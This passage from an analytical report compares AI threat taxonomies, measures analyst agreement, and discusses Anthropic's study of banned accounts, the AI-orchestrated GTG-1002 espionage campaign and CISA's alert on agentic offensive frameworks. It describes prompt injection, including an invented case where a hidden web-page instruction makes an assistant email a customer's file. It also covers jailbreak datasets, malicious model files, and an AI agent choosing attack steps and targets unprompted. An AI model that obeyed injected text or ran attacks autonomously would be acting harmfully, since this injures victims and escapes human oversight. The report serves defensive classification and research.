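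Missing entries are easy to fix, but the catalogues also divide attacks at different points, which is a harder problem. Kiribuchi and colleagues treat prompt injection as one attack, which corresponds to six entries in NIST's taxonomy and four techniques in ATLAS. Part of the difference arises because NIST sorts attacks by goal. For example, it has separate entries for indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs", which Kiribuchi and colleagues regard as the same attack.

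A single entry can also cover several attacks. NIST's entry for reconstruction covers three, and its entry for model extraction (NISTAML.031) covers copying a model either through repeated queries or with Rowhammer, a hardware attack. A company warned about NISTAML.031 wouldn't know whether to limit queries or protect its hardware.

Only three of the 16 attacks in their tables correspond to a single NIST number that no other attack shares, and only three correspond to a single ATLAS technique in the same way. Membership inference, establishing whether a particular record was in the training data, is the only attack with a unique match in both frameworks. For any other attack, an analyst who translated a label from one framework to another and back could end up with a different label.

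These tables reflect the judgement of three people who were also presenting a simpler scheme of their own, and others might have found more matches. Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, instead tested the fit by reading 52 ATLAS case studies, probably the whole collection at the time, for the risks in OWASP's list for language-model applications. They used directed content analysis, which starts from existing categories rather than deriving new ones. They found "substantial but uneven alignment", with three kinds of gap.

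Some OWASP categories rarely appeared in the ATLAS cases. One would expect this of a category like misinformation, which doesn't require an attacker.

Some vulnerabilities were also specific to a modality, a kind of data such as text, images or sound. OWASP wrote its list for language models, so it has no obvious place for an attack like the one on Cylance's malware detector, which scanned files.

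OWASP's list doesn't cover how attackers prepare. For example, training a substitute for the target model is a recognised ATLAS technique, but at that stage the target's developer hasn't yet made any mistake that OWASP could list. That is reasonable in a list for developers, but a company that kept only OWASP labels would have no record of the preparation, which might have given it early warning.

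Some ATLAS cases are exercises, so the study can't show how much actual crime either framework covers. It also started from ATLAS, so its results could not include events that MITRE had never written up.

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, searched for those events. They collected 26 threats from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers, 93 in all. AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o did much of the searching and extraction. The researchers concluded that ATLAS lacked many threats, and singled out 26 scenarios that MITRE could add as case studies, 12 from the incident database and 14 from well-known papers.

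However, Foundjem and colleagues described all 26 scenarios with techniques already in ATLAS or ATT&CK, such as Craft Adversarial Data and Evade ML Model. The study therefore mainly found missing cases, and is much weaker evidence of missing categories.

Its design also made missing categories hard to find. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database by keyword and got 254 attacks. They kept only the 18 that involved tactics or techniques in ATLAS or ATT&CK, and removing duplicates left 12. This filter would have excluded any attack that needed a new category, so the 236 they set aside could include such attacks.

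Some of the 12 were outside the scope of ATLAS. In one, criminals cloned a company director's voice to steal $35 million, which is an attack using AI rather than on AI. In another, a drone that may have been acting without human control attacked fighters in Libya. The table of results appears to list the drone attack partly as Cost Harvesting, the ATLAS technique for running up a victim's computing bills. Analysts can end up with poor matches like this when they have to choose from a list that wasn't designed for the case.

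The study also shows why it's worth checking a label against its source. It gives the "ATLAS ID" of model extraction as EXF-T1041, but ATLAS identifiers look like AML.T0051. In ATT&CK, T1041 is a different attack, in which data is stolen over a channel that the attacker already uses to control a computer.

### Measuring whether two analysts agree

A taxonomy with broad enough categories can cover every incident even if analysts disagree about where each one belongs. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) proposes nine domains containing 53 specific threats, and reports that they covered every one of 133 incidents from 2025. But the domains include privacy, misuse and adversarial attacks, and an analyst could argue for putting EchoLeak in any of these three.

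To test agreement, a researcher can give two analysts the same incident reports and the same definitions, have them work without conferring, and compare their answers. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which they chose the same label. Some of those matches would occur by luck, however, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

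A kappa of 1 means that the analysts always agreed, and 0 means that they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Suppose two analysts sort 100 cases into "injection" and "other":

| | Second analyst: injection | Second analyst: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst: injection | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First analyst: other | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two analysts agree on 45 + 35 = 80 cases, so observed agreement is 0.80. The first uses "injection" 60% of the time and the second 50% of the time. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have chosen "injection" in 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of cases and "other" in 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means the analysts achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance.

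The correction matters most when one label dominates. Suppose each analyst labels 95 out of 100 cases as prompt injection. They would agree on about 90 cases by chance alone. If they agreed on 92, kappa would be only about 0.16, and their labels would be almost no use for telling the rarer attacks apart.

In the table, the first analyst chose "injection" in 15 cases where the second chose "other", and the opposite happened only five times. Carelessness would probably produce a more even split. The first analyst seems to be using a broader definition of "injection", and clarifying the boundary in the taxonomy could address this.

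The standard version of kappa assumes one label per case, but EchoLeak could reasonably have two or more in most of these frameworks. A researcher would have to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each label, or use a different measure. A high kappa also doesn't show that the labels are right. Two analysts who both relied on Aviatrix's page would agree perfectly that EchoLeak involved a malicious link.

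Foundjem and colleagues report a very high kappa of 0.93, but it measures agreement on tags for the stage of a system's life cycle at which a flaw arises, the layer of software it affects and the part of the infrastructure an attacker finally reaches, not on attack labels. The researchers write that two security professionals "double-checked" the tags. If the professionals reviewed existing tags rather than assigning their own, they would probably agree more often. The figure is therefore weak evidence that two analysts would choose the same ATLAS technique for EchoLeak.

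A direct test would take little work, because MITRE's case studies already label each step with a technique. A researcher could remove the labels, ask several analysts to label the steps themselves, and compare their labels with one another's and with MITRE's.

### What happened with ATT&CK

The best numbers on inconsistent labelling come from ordinary cybersecurity, where ATT&CK has had years to mature. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examines Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, three products that monitor computers for signs of an attack. Each product contains hundreds of detection rules, which search for suspicious behaviour, and the vendor labels each rule with ATT&CK techniques. When a rule raises an alarm, these labels help an analyst understand what the attacker may be doing.

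The researchers collected 2,251 labelled rules in October 2022. They searched the descriptions for named threats, such as a piece of malware, a criminal group or a CVE number, and found 37 that appeared in the rules of at least two products. They then compared the techniques each vendor had attached to the same threat.

For 19 of the 37 threats, no two products shared a technique. The products matched completely on only one threat. Overall, they agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5%. For the nine threats that appeared in all three products, they agreed on four of 141 labels. For the criminal group FIN7, Splunk used nine techniques, Elastic three and Carbon Black two, with no overlap.

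Virkud and colleagues don't report a kappa, but chance can't explain much of the agreement, because the version of ATT&CK they used had 191 techniques. A better objection is that the vendors may have been describing different things. A group like FIN7 takes many steps during an attack, and one product may look for how it gets in while another looks for how it steals data. In that case both sets of labels could be correct, and the low percentages would overstate the problem.

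The researchers acknowledge this, so their comparisons of individual rules are more convincing than the totals. Elastic and Splunk each had a rule for suspicious uses of nslookup, a standard Windows program that looks up internet addresses. The rules were almost the same, and many events would have set off both, but Elastic labelled the behaviour as a way for attackers to communicate with a computer they control, while Splunk labelled it as a way to steal data. Analysts investigating the same event could therefore form different views of the attacker's purpose depending on which product their company had bought.

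Carbon Black labelled CVE-2021-4034, a flaw that lets an attacker gain higher privileges on a computer, as Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism, while Elastic and Splunk labelled it Exploitation for Privilege Escalation. Virkud and colleagues thought both labels fitted, and found MITRE's descriptions of the two techniques hard to tell apart. They also found similar rules with different labels within one vendor's product, so differences between companies can't fully explain the inconsistent labels.

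It's uncertain how far these results carry over to AI. ATLAS has fewer techniques than ATT&CK, which should make agreement easier, but analysts have had less practice with it, and some of its techniques overlap similarly. For example, an instruction hidden in a document that an assistant later retrieves could count as prompt injection, as poisoning of the material the assistant searches, or as context poisoning if the instruction persists.

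People also disagree about how much inconsistency matters. When Virkud and colleagues presented their results to MITRE staff, one staff member argued that varied labels might be a good thing, as long as people judge products by what they detect. The researchers accept that experienced analysts can cope with varied labels when they use ATT&CK to explain an attack. They object to using the labels as a score, because if one vendor counts a technique as covered where another would count a gap, the percentage of ATT&CK that a product covers doesn't show which attacks it would catch. A cyber risk company told them that some of its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

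The same distinction applies to AI incidents. A security team can work with either "prompt injection" or "data leakage" as a label for EchoLeak if it also has the full description. But someone who counts labels from several organisations to see which attacks are increasing has only the labels, and can't tell whether attackers changed their behaviour or different people did the labelling.

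## Do attackers who use AI need new categories?

The comparisons so far mostly concerned attacks on AI. ATT&CK is the natural catalogue for attacks that use AI, because their targets are usually ordinary computer systems. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argued that ATT&CK has no categories for the behaviour that distinguished its most dangerous users. Almost six months later, CISA told organisations that attackers' AI agents don't change the tactics or techniques they face. Both can be right, because Anthropic was mainly concerned with who decides each step of an attack, and CISA with what the steps are.

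### What Anthropic counted

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had found the accounts. The researchers chose them from a larger set banned in that period because Anthropic knew enough about what the users had done to describe it in ATT&CK's terms.

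They summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics in that version and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. There are about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so an observation is probably one technique found in one account, not a single action or attack.

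Most of the users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 in the sample, 560 developed malware with Claude, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which requires the attacker to already be inside a network. Those 54 averaged a risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that more attackers are using AI and that their activities are becoming riskier. The percentages support the second conclusion better than the first, because a share of a selected sample can't show how many attackers there are. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. A more capable model could also have raised scores by giving more help with the same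 request.

But the type of work changed. Account discovery, in which an attacker looks for user accounts on a system, appeared 8.9% more often in the second half of the year, and phishing appeared 8.6% less often. Both changes are consistent with more users bringing Claude into attacks already under way.

The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the risk score was only 0.27, which means it accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. The median stayed at 16 techniques in both halves of the year while the scores rose, so an analyst who ranked attackers by the number of techniques would have missed the change.

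Technical skill and choice of interface, two other common guides to an attacker's risk, did no better. Skill correlated at 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and users of the chat interface, the API and the coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so using an agent did not in itself set an attacker apart.

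### Adding risks instead of multiplying them

Anthropic's AI Risk Enablement Score combines the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact.

The usual formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. That makes sense for judging whether an attack will succeed. Anthropic adds the components instead, because it wanted to know which users deserve attention, including those who hadn't harmed anyone yet.

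The following example is invented and simpler than Anthropic's actual score. It rates each of the three components from 0 to 10 and weights them equally.

| Invented case | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Sum (out of 30) | Product (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal builds working malware but has no known victim | 9 | 8 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| A novice produces a dangerous program by accident | 0 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 0 |
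| A petty criminal gets some help with a minor attack | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 |

Multiplication ranks the petty criminal first and gives the other two a risk of zero, while addition ranks the petty criminal last. Addition is more useful to a company that can ban the malware author before there is a victim.

However, the score can't be read as a probability of success, as Guru and colleagues point out. The rise from 33% to 56% doesn't show that more attacks succeeded, and some of the accounts behind it may have harmed nobody. Adding the components into one score also hides how accounts differ. The criminal and the novice are only two points apart, but a company would probably want to ban the criminal and warn the novice.

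### The campaign that scored 100

The main evidence for new categories comes from a single espionage campaign. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Only some of the attempts succeeded. TechNadu's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* reports that people chose the targets and oversaw the main points of escalation, while AI carried out 80–90% of the operation.

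GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, but it did not use an unusual number of techniques. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics, comparable to the counts for dozens of medium-risk users. Several low-risk users used more than 30.

The researchers attribute the difference to how the group linked the techniques. A typical attacker might ask a model for a program, run it, look at the result and ask another question. GTG-1002 had built software around Claude that let the model carry out a step, examine the result and choose the next step itself. An analyst who recorded only the techniques could list the same ones for both, even though GTG-1002 could leave most of the work to a machine while the typical attacker had to stay at the keyboard.

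Guru and colleagues name three behaviours that have no ATT&CK identifier: an agent linking the stages of an attack by itself, an agent changing course in real time, and an AI directing execution without human intervention. They propose adding "cross-cutting categories" to ATT&CK for such behaviour, and report that Anthropic was discussing this with MITRE.

A category for attacks with "no human intervention" would exclude GTG-1002, the campaign that inspired the proposal, because people supervised it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* has a section headed "AI-driven autonomous operations with human supervision". MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, the ATT&CK record of the case, states that the attackers reviewed and approved a summary of the collected data before sending the data out.

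The score of 100 is also weak evidence that orchestration was what mattered. GTG-1002 was state-sponsored, which would raise its threat profile, and it broke into government and critical infrastructure targets, which would raise its impact. It would probably have scored highly even if people had run every step by hand. The score also includes the model's contribution, so an attacker who leaves more work to the model will tend to score higher by design. Isolating the effect of orchestration would require comparing campaigns with similar attackers, targets and results, some run by agents and some by people.

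The researchers checked one component of the score, technical sophistication, for circularity. When they removed it, the top six users stayed in the same order and the overall ranking barely changed. Removing the model's contribution would be a more relevant test of the claim about orchestration.

### Could the study have found behaviour outside ATT&CK?

All 13,873 observations fitted a category in ATT&CK. The researchers had looked for ATT&CK techniques, so their method could hardly have produced any other result, and the fit is little evidence that the catalogue is complete.

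Suppose an agent searched a network, found two databases and decided to pursue the second without asking anyone. Someone extracting ATT&CK techniques from a summary of the attack would record the search and the discovery but have no category for the decision, so it would be missing from the data rather than recorded as an observation that didn't fit. The study that used an incident database to look for gaps in ATLAS had a similar problem, since it discarded incidents that didn't involve existing tactics or techniques.

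Anthropic evidently knew of behaviour that the count left out. Guru and colleagues mention new detection signals for patterns of misuse that "don't map cleanly" to ATT&CK, including autonomous execution over many steps. They may well be right that ATT&CK has a gap, but their evidence comes from investigating cases like GTG-1002. The 13,873 observations can't show how large the gap is or how many of the 832 accounts it affects.

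A better test would start with a random sample of banned accounts. Analysts would describe what happened in their own words before anyone consulted ATT&CK, and a second team would then try to match the descriptions to ATT&CK techniques. The share of descriptions that matched no technique would estimate how much ATT&CK misses.

Anthropic also chose the sample and the score, and it supplied the model whose contribution it was scoring. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the results, because high scores make Claude look dangerous but also make it look capable and Anthropic look vigilant. Outsiders can't easily check the results, because Anthropic anonymised the data and, like other AI companies, decides what to disclose about its users.

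The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught misusing Claude. Using the LameHug malware would not by itself put its operators in the sample, because LameHug queried a different company's model. The study also covers only the parts of an attack that involved Claude, so the low figure for lateral movement could mean that few attackers got that far or that many did so with other tools.

### CISA's case against new techniques

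On 30 November 2026 CISA issued an alert about agentic offensive frameworks, software packages that use language-model agents to automate stages of an attack. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that CISA has responded to "numerous incidents" involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. The frameworks let attackers work faster, target more organisations and try a wider variety of routes into each one, but CISA states that they do not change the tactics, techniques and procedures that attackers use, or the vulnerabilities they target.

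THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that research published around the Black Hat security conference in August had also found that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing familiar methods. In a talk listed in MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argues more generally that attackers have relied on the same small set of techniques for years, and that new technology helps to create an "illusion of change".

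If this is right, there is a practical reason to avoid new categories. A company that hears about a new kind of attack may buy a new kind of product when it would be better off fixing known flaws and limiting what each account can do. Most of CISA's advice is made up of familiar measures like these.

CISA doesn't publish figures for the techniques it observed, so its claim is harder to check than Anthropic's. The two organisations also see different parts of an attack. CISA usually sees what the attacker did to the victim's systems, where a command may look the same whether a person or an agent issued it. Anthropic can see the conversation in which the person or agent decided to issue it. CISA could therefore be right that the techniques are unchanged, but it isn't well placed to notice whether agents have begun choosing them instead of people.

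Part of CISA's advice depends on the difference. It tells organisations to watch for high-volume bursts of activity, to prepare response plans for incidents involving these frameworks, and to decide in advance who may take containment measures that have already been approved and tested. The last measure matters because, as Zorz (2026) reports in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, an intrusion can now go from a first foothold to data theft in minutes, which leaves no time for a response that relies only on people. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) calls this "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". A defender could therefore need a different plan even if the attacker's techniques are the same as before.

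The likely victims may change as well. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems, whose argument Zorz summarises, argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and focused on valuable targets, while everyone else mostly faced automated scanning. Agents are cheap enough to use for closely examining a small company's forgotten websites and home-made software. A small company that had relied on being uninteresting to attackers would have to raise its estimate of the risk, but a list of techniques wouldn't show that the risk had changed.

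Speed is a poor test of autonomy, however. Zorz notes that the current frameworks give up stealth for speed, but TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (2026) reports that some Chinese hackers run slow, quiet attacks with AI. A defender who used bursts of activity to identify agents would miss these attacks, and might also mistake an ordinary script for an agent, since a script can work through thousands of addresses quickly without making any decisions.

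### A technique, or a property of the campaign?

MITRE could record autonomy as another technique. ATT&CK already has some techniques partly about automation, such as Automated Collection, which MITRE lists for GTG-1002. Security products use technique identifiers, so a new identifier would be easy to adopt.

ATT&CK groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at a given stage, and autonomous orchestration can run through all the tactics. To add it as a technique, MITRE would have to repeat it under every tactic or create a tactic that isn't an attacker's goal. Orchestration also comes in degrees, so analysts would need a cut-off to decide whether a campaign used it, and two analysts could easily choose different ones.

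Sophos offers a scale instead. It divides malicious use of AI into three levels, which it describes as a "gradient of autonomy".

| Level | What the AI does | One of Sophos's examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | Produces code, a website or a message that a person then uses | Scripts for attacks on Mexican government bodies |
| AI-augmented | Adds to an existing capability during the attack | LameHug |
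| AI-orchestrated | Carries out the steps towards a goal that a person has set | GTG-1002 |

Sophos intends its taxonomy for triage. An analyst quickly labels an incident when it arrives, then turns to a more detailed framework such as ATLAS. The scale suits triage because its levels call for different responses. Existing tools may catch AI-generated malware, because detection depends on the finished file. LameHug's commands varied, however, so outgoing requests to a language model were among the few reliable signs of it.

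The scale is less consistent as a measure of autonomy. Its middle level includes both LameHug, which got its commands from a model while running, and the use of a cloned voice in a live fraud call, where a person may control the whole conversation. The level seems to depend only partly on how much the AI decides, and also on when the attacker uses it.

A single label also can't describe a campaign in which the AI's role varied. Sophos places the scripts from the Mexican attacks at the lowest level and other aspects of the same attacks at the highest. It notes that an attacker might break in by hand and then leave the rest to an AI agent.

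The Mexican case also shows why an analyst might want to record who made a particular decision. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used commercial AI to compromise 11 government organisations and a water utility, according to *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* by the industrial security firm Dragos. Dragos found that the AI had identified a neighbouring industrial control environment without being prompted about such systems. VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems* reports that the attacker did not get into that environment and that AI created no new industrial attack techniques.

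An ATT&CK analyst could record this as ordinary discovery, and CISA's description would still be accurate. But Dragos thought the intrusion stood out because of the unprompted choice, not the attack's sophistication. Security teams often estimate risk by asking who would want to attack them and why. That reasoning becomes less reliable if an agent can find a target its operator hadn't thought of.

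A better record would keep the techniques as they are and treat autonomy as a property of the campaign, with enough detail to show where the agent was in charge. Here is an invented example:

| Stage | Who chose the step | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Person | Person |
| Discovery | Agent | Agent |
| Theft of data | Person | Agent |

In this design, autonomy is a facet, meaning a separate question asked of every case. "Unknown" would have to be an acceptable answer, because victims often can't tell whether a person or an AI chose a step. It would also help to record whether the answer came from an AI company's logs or from a guess based on the attack's speed.

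Recording the stages separately would also remain useful if agents become standard tools for attackers. A single "agentic" label would then apply to nearly every case, but a table like this one could still separate a campaign in which a person chose the targets from one in which an agent did. The table would take more work to fill in, and many incident reports may not contain enough information to complete it.

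This is close to Anthropic's proposal for "cross-cutting categories", and it doesn't contradict CISA's claim that the techniques are the same.

### What ATT&CK version 20 added

MITRE released version 19 of ATT&CK on 28 April 2026, splitting the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Anthropic's study, published on 3 June, still used Defense Evasion, which was the largest category in its data, with 84% of the accounts using at least one of its techniques. Anyone comparing those results with ones classified under version 19 has to divide the Defense Evasion data between the two new tactics.

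Version 19 of ATT&CK also added two techniques that concern AI, Query Public AI Services and Generate Content, as the security company SCYTHE noted. By then the catalogue included the GTG-1002 campaign, but neither the campaign record nor the new techniques gave analysts an identifier for orchestration. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that MITRE focuses on behaviour rather than tools.

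Under this approach, MITRE's record for GTG-1002 shows the AI's independence only in the written descriptions, for example in a remark that Claude Code collected data "without human direction". The record lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques for the campaign, compared with Anthropic's 30, and omits three that Guru and colleagues mention as partial signs of how agentic the operation was. MITRE cites Anthropic's public report from November 2025, whereas Anthropic had access to the accounts themselves, which could explain the difference.

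MITRE released version 20 on 13 October 2026. In its release notes, MITRE lists "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" among the main changes, along with a new campaign record for the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The part of the catalogue that covers ordinary business systems grew from 222 to 227 techniques and from 475 to 479 sub-techniques.

Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* marks nine entries as new, including Direct Prompt Injection, Indirect Prompt Injection and Anti-Automation Evasion. Judging by its name and its place under Stealth, the last covers ways around controls that block automated activity. A Japanese trade report, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), also mentions the theft of data through AI agents and of passwords created for individual apps.

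Most of the AI-related additions concern attacks on AI, whereas Anthropic's complaint was about agents that attackers use. Prompt injection is an attack on AI, and the theft of data through an agent probably refers mainly to agents that the victim uses. NIST and OWASP also cover attacks on agents, so version 20 brings ATT&CK closer to the frameworks for attacks on AI. None of the additions that these sources name is a technique for using an agent to link the stages of an attack, and MITRE kept the same 15 tactics.

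The new Mexican record partly follows the campaign-level approach, as the GTG-1002 record did, but both rely on written descriptions, which are hard to search or count. The nearest identifier in the GTG-1002 record is Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence, which means that the attackers acquired access to an AI system. It could apply equally to someone who used a chatbot to write one phishing email. To find out whether agents were running more campaigns, an analyst would have to read the descriptions. That is feasible for the 61 campaigns in version 20, but not for a feed of thousands of incident reports.

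## Why are attacks on AI systems so poorly recorded?

Public records of attacks on AI systems are scarce, and an attack category is useful only once someone has recorded an attack that belongs in it. Some attacks leave traces that are hard to describe in a form other defenders can search for. Others are well documented but fit poorly in the main public databases, which collect harms or product flaws.

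### Indicators for AI systems

In the SharePoint case, defenders could search for a file name, a hash and a few network addresses. The closest equivalent for AI is a malicious model file. Developers often download models from public sites such as Hugging Face, and some of the files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. An attacker can publish a model that takes over the computer of anyone who loads it. Krawczyk and colleagues list the hashes of files from two malicious models on Hugging Face and a related network address, which come from an investigation by the security company ReversingLabs. A company could load these into its existing monitoring tools.

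Most other attacks on AI would need new kinds of indicator. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest suspicious model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), unusual patterns in a dataset, and modified training scripts. For prompt injection, the indicator could be the text of the hostile prompt. These are mostly proposals, since the researchers leave designing and testing them to future work.

An exact hash works badly for identifying many malicious AI files because any change to a file produces an unrelated hash. If an attacker slightly changes one of a model's several billion weights, the model behaves as before and still carries its malicious code, but its hash no longer matches anything on a defender's list.

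Similarity hashing gives similar files similar fingerprints. Software compares two fingerprints by counting the positions where they differ, a count called the Hamming distance. If a malicious model has the fingerprint 10110100 and an altered copy has 10110110, only the seventh bit differs, so the distance is 1. A tool that accepts a distance of 1 would catch the copy, which a tool that requires an exact match would miss.

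Accepting larger distances catches more altered copies but also produces more false alarms. There are 256 possible eight-bit fingerprints. If harmless models were spread evenly among them, the tool would flag these shares by accident:

| Largest distance that counts as a match | Matching fingerprints | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 9 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 37 | 14.5% |

Real fingerprints are much longer, which makes accidental matches rarer. But harmless models aren't spread evenly, because many developers adapt the same popular models. An attacker can adapt them too, so a malicious model may closely resemble many legitimate ones.

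Krawczyk and colleagues consider several methods that defenders could adapt. TLSH and LZJD, which come from malware analysis, summarise a file's contents. Deep hashing uses a neural network to compute a fingerprint from features such as a model's weights or architecture. The researchers don't report tests of any of these methods on malicious models, so the rates of missed matches and false alarms are unknown.

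Similarity hashing is also a poor way to find a small amount of poisoned data. If an attacker alters 100 records in a dataset of a million, the poisoned and clean versions should have almost the same fingerprint. An exact hash works better if the publisher has released the hash of the clean version, because any mismatch is a warning. But it doesn't help if the attacker altered the data before the publisher computed the hash.

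Hostile prompts are even harder to fingerprint because attackers can reword them. A useful fingerprint would have to capture the instruction's meaning, but it might then also match a security manual that quotes the instruction as an example.

### Collections of hostile prompts

Developers train and test filters on several public datasets that contain hostile prompts. Krawczyk and colleagues report that the security company HiddenLayer rated these datasets and found that their quality varies widely. One recommended dataset, from Qualifire, has 5,000 samples. About 40% are jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model past its restrictions), and the rest are harmless.

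HackAPrompt is by far the largest dataset in the review, with 602,000 samples, but it is not recommended because it has no labels and covers a narrow range of attacks. Another dataset that is not recommended repackages HackAPrompt and has errors in its labels, and a third was probably the work of one person. A developer who combined all three could have a huge collection with little variety.

Even the good datasets are weak evidence about real attacks. Some of the prompts come from hacking games, and a prompt without a date, target or result doesn't show that anyone used it against a real company. The 602,000 samples in HackAPrompt are therefore useful for testing defences but shouldn't be counted as real attacks.

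### Three kinds of source

Krawczyk and colleagues divide sources of AI threat intelligence into three groups, by whether they mainly describe vulnerabilities, incidents or adversaries. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, is their main example of the vulnerability group. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is the main incident source, and MITRE's ATLAS is the main source on adversaries. They consider AIID and ATLAS the most mature and reliable, and think AVID is promising but needs more contributors.

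AVID's numbers support that view. Its 40 public vulnerabilities all date from 2022 or 2023. Of the ten reports that Krawczyk and colleagues found, five were from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025.

AVID has since rebuilt the database around general-purpose AI systems and begun to list reports from 2026, but it says that it has not yet published new vulnerability records and that the definition of an AI vulnerability is still evolving. It now sorts reports into four types by the strength of the evidence, from an "issue", based on one or a few samples, to a "detection", where a measured failure crosses a threshold or passes a statistical test. This helps readers judge whether a failure is real, but even a "detection" need not involve an attacker.

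One reason for the low numbers was the length of the submission form, which almost all of AVID's early contributors had trouble with, according to AVID's account of the rebuild. A short form would attract more reports but leave out details that defenders need. AVID's solution is software that fills in records from automated scanner results. This could produce more records, and more complete ones, but a rise in reports might then only mean that people were running more scans.

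AIID is much larger. In March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports, or about four reports per incident. It added 148 incident numbers between May and July, ending with 1618, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). An earlier roundup by Atherton gives 108 for November 2025 to January 2026. The 37% increase could reflect more incidents, more submissions or faster work by the editors.

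Other ways of counting give very different totals. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, draws on news reports and listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. One recent entry concerned deepfakes in online shopping scams, which are attacks using AI rather than attacks on it. The OECD notes that incidents have been getting more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news, so someone could truthfully report either a rise or a fall from the same data.

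Some totals are hard to trace. Krawczyk and colleagues cite Olutimehin and colleagues (2025), who counted 500 adversarial attacks in a "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset". ATLAS had only 33 case studies in September 2025, so the figure can't be a count of those.

### What a record of harm leaves out

Editors of AIID can add classifications from other organisations to an incident. The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes the type of harm, the sector and the parties involved. For an event to qualify as AI harm, it must have four elements:

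- an entity that experienced the harm
- a harmful event or issue
- an AI system that was implicated
- a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour.

These criteria are sensible for studying harm because they exclude failures unrelated to AI. But they also exclude failed attacks and flaws that researchers found before they caused harm. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, has no known victim, so it would not qualify, although it is far more useful to a defender than many accidents that would.

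GMF (Goals, Methods, and Failures) is more technical. It links a system's purpose, such as recognising faces, to the AI method it used and the likely cause of its failure, such as too little training data. Incident reports are often short and incomplete, so annotators can record how confident they are and quote the text that supports their judgement. The goals in GMF are the system's, not an attacker's. Krawczyk and colleagues say this in one section of their review, but in another they say GMF records the adversary's intent. An analyst who relied on the second description could mistake the system's purpose for an attacker's motive.

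Suppose again that an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and a company's AI assistant reads them and emails the attacker a customer's file. A CSET record could show that a customer suffered a loss of privacy because of the assistant. A GMF record could add that the assistant was based on a language model and suggest why it failed. Another company with a similar assistant would also want to know:

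- the wording of the instructions, and how the attacker hid them
- the version of the model, and the tools and permissions the assistant had
- the address that received the file
- whether any filter or log had detected the attack.

A journalist writing about the customer would have little reason to include most of these facts, and the company might not disclose them. Even if AIID's editors tried to fill in every optional field, they could use only what the reports contained.

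AVID collects some of the missing information. According to AVID's comparison with other databases, its records include reproducible details about particular models and datasets, whereas AIID contains reports about deployed systems. Using both would give a defender a better picture, but AVID has so few records that most incidents in AIID probably have no matching entry.

### Which AI flaws can have a CVE number?

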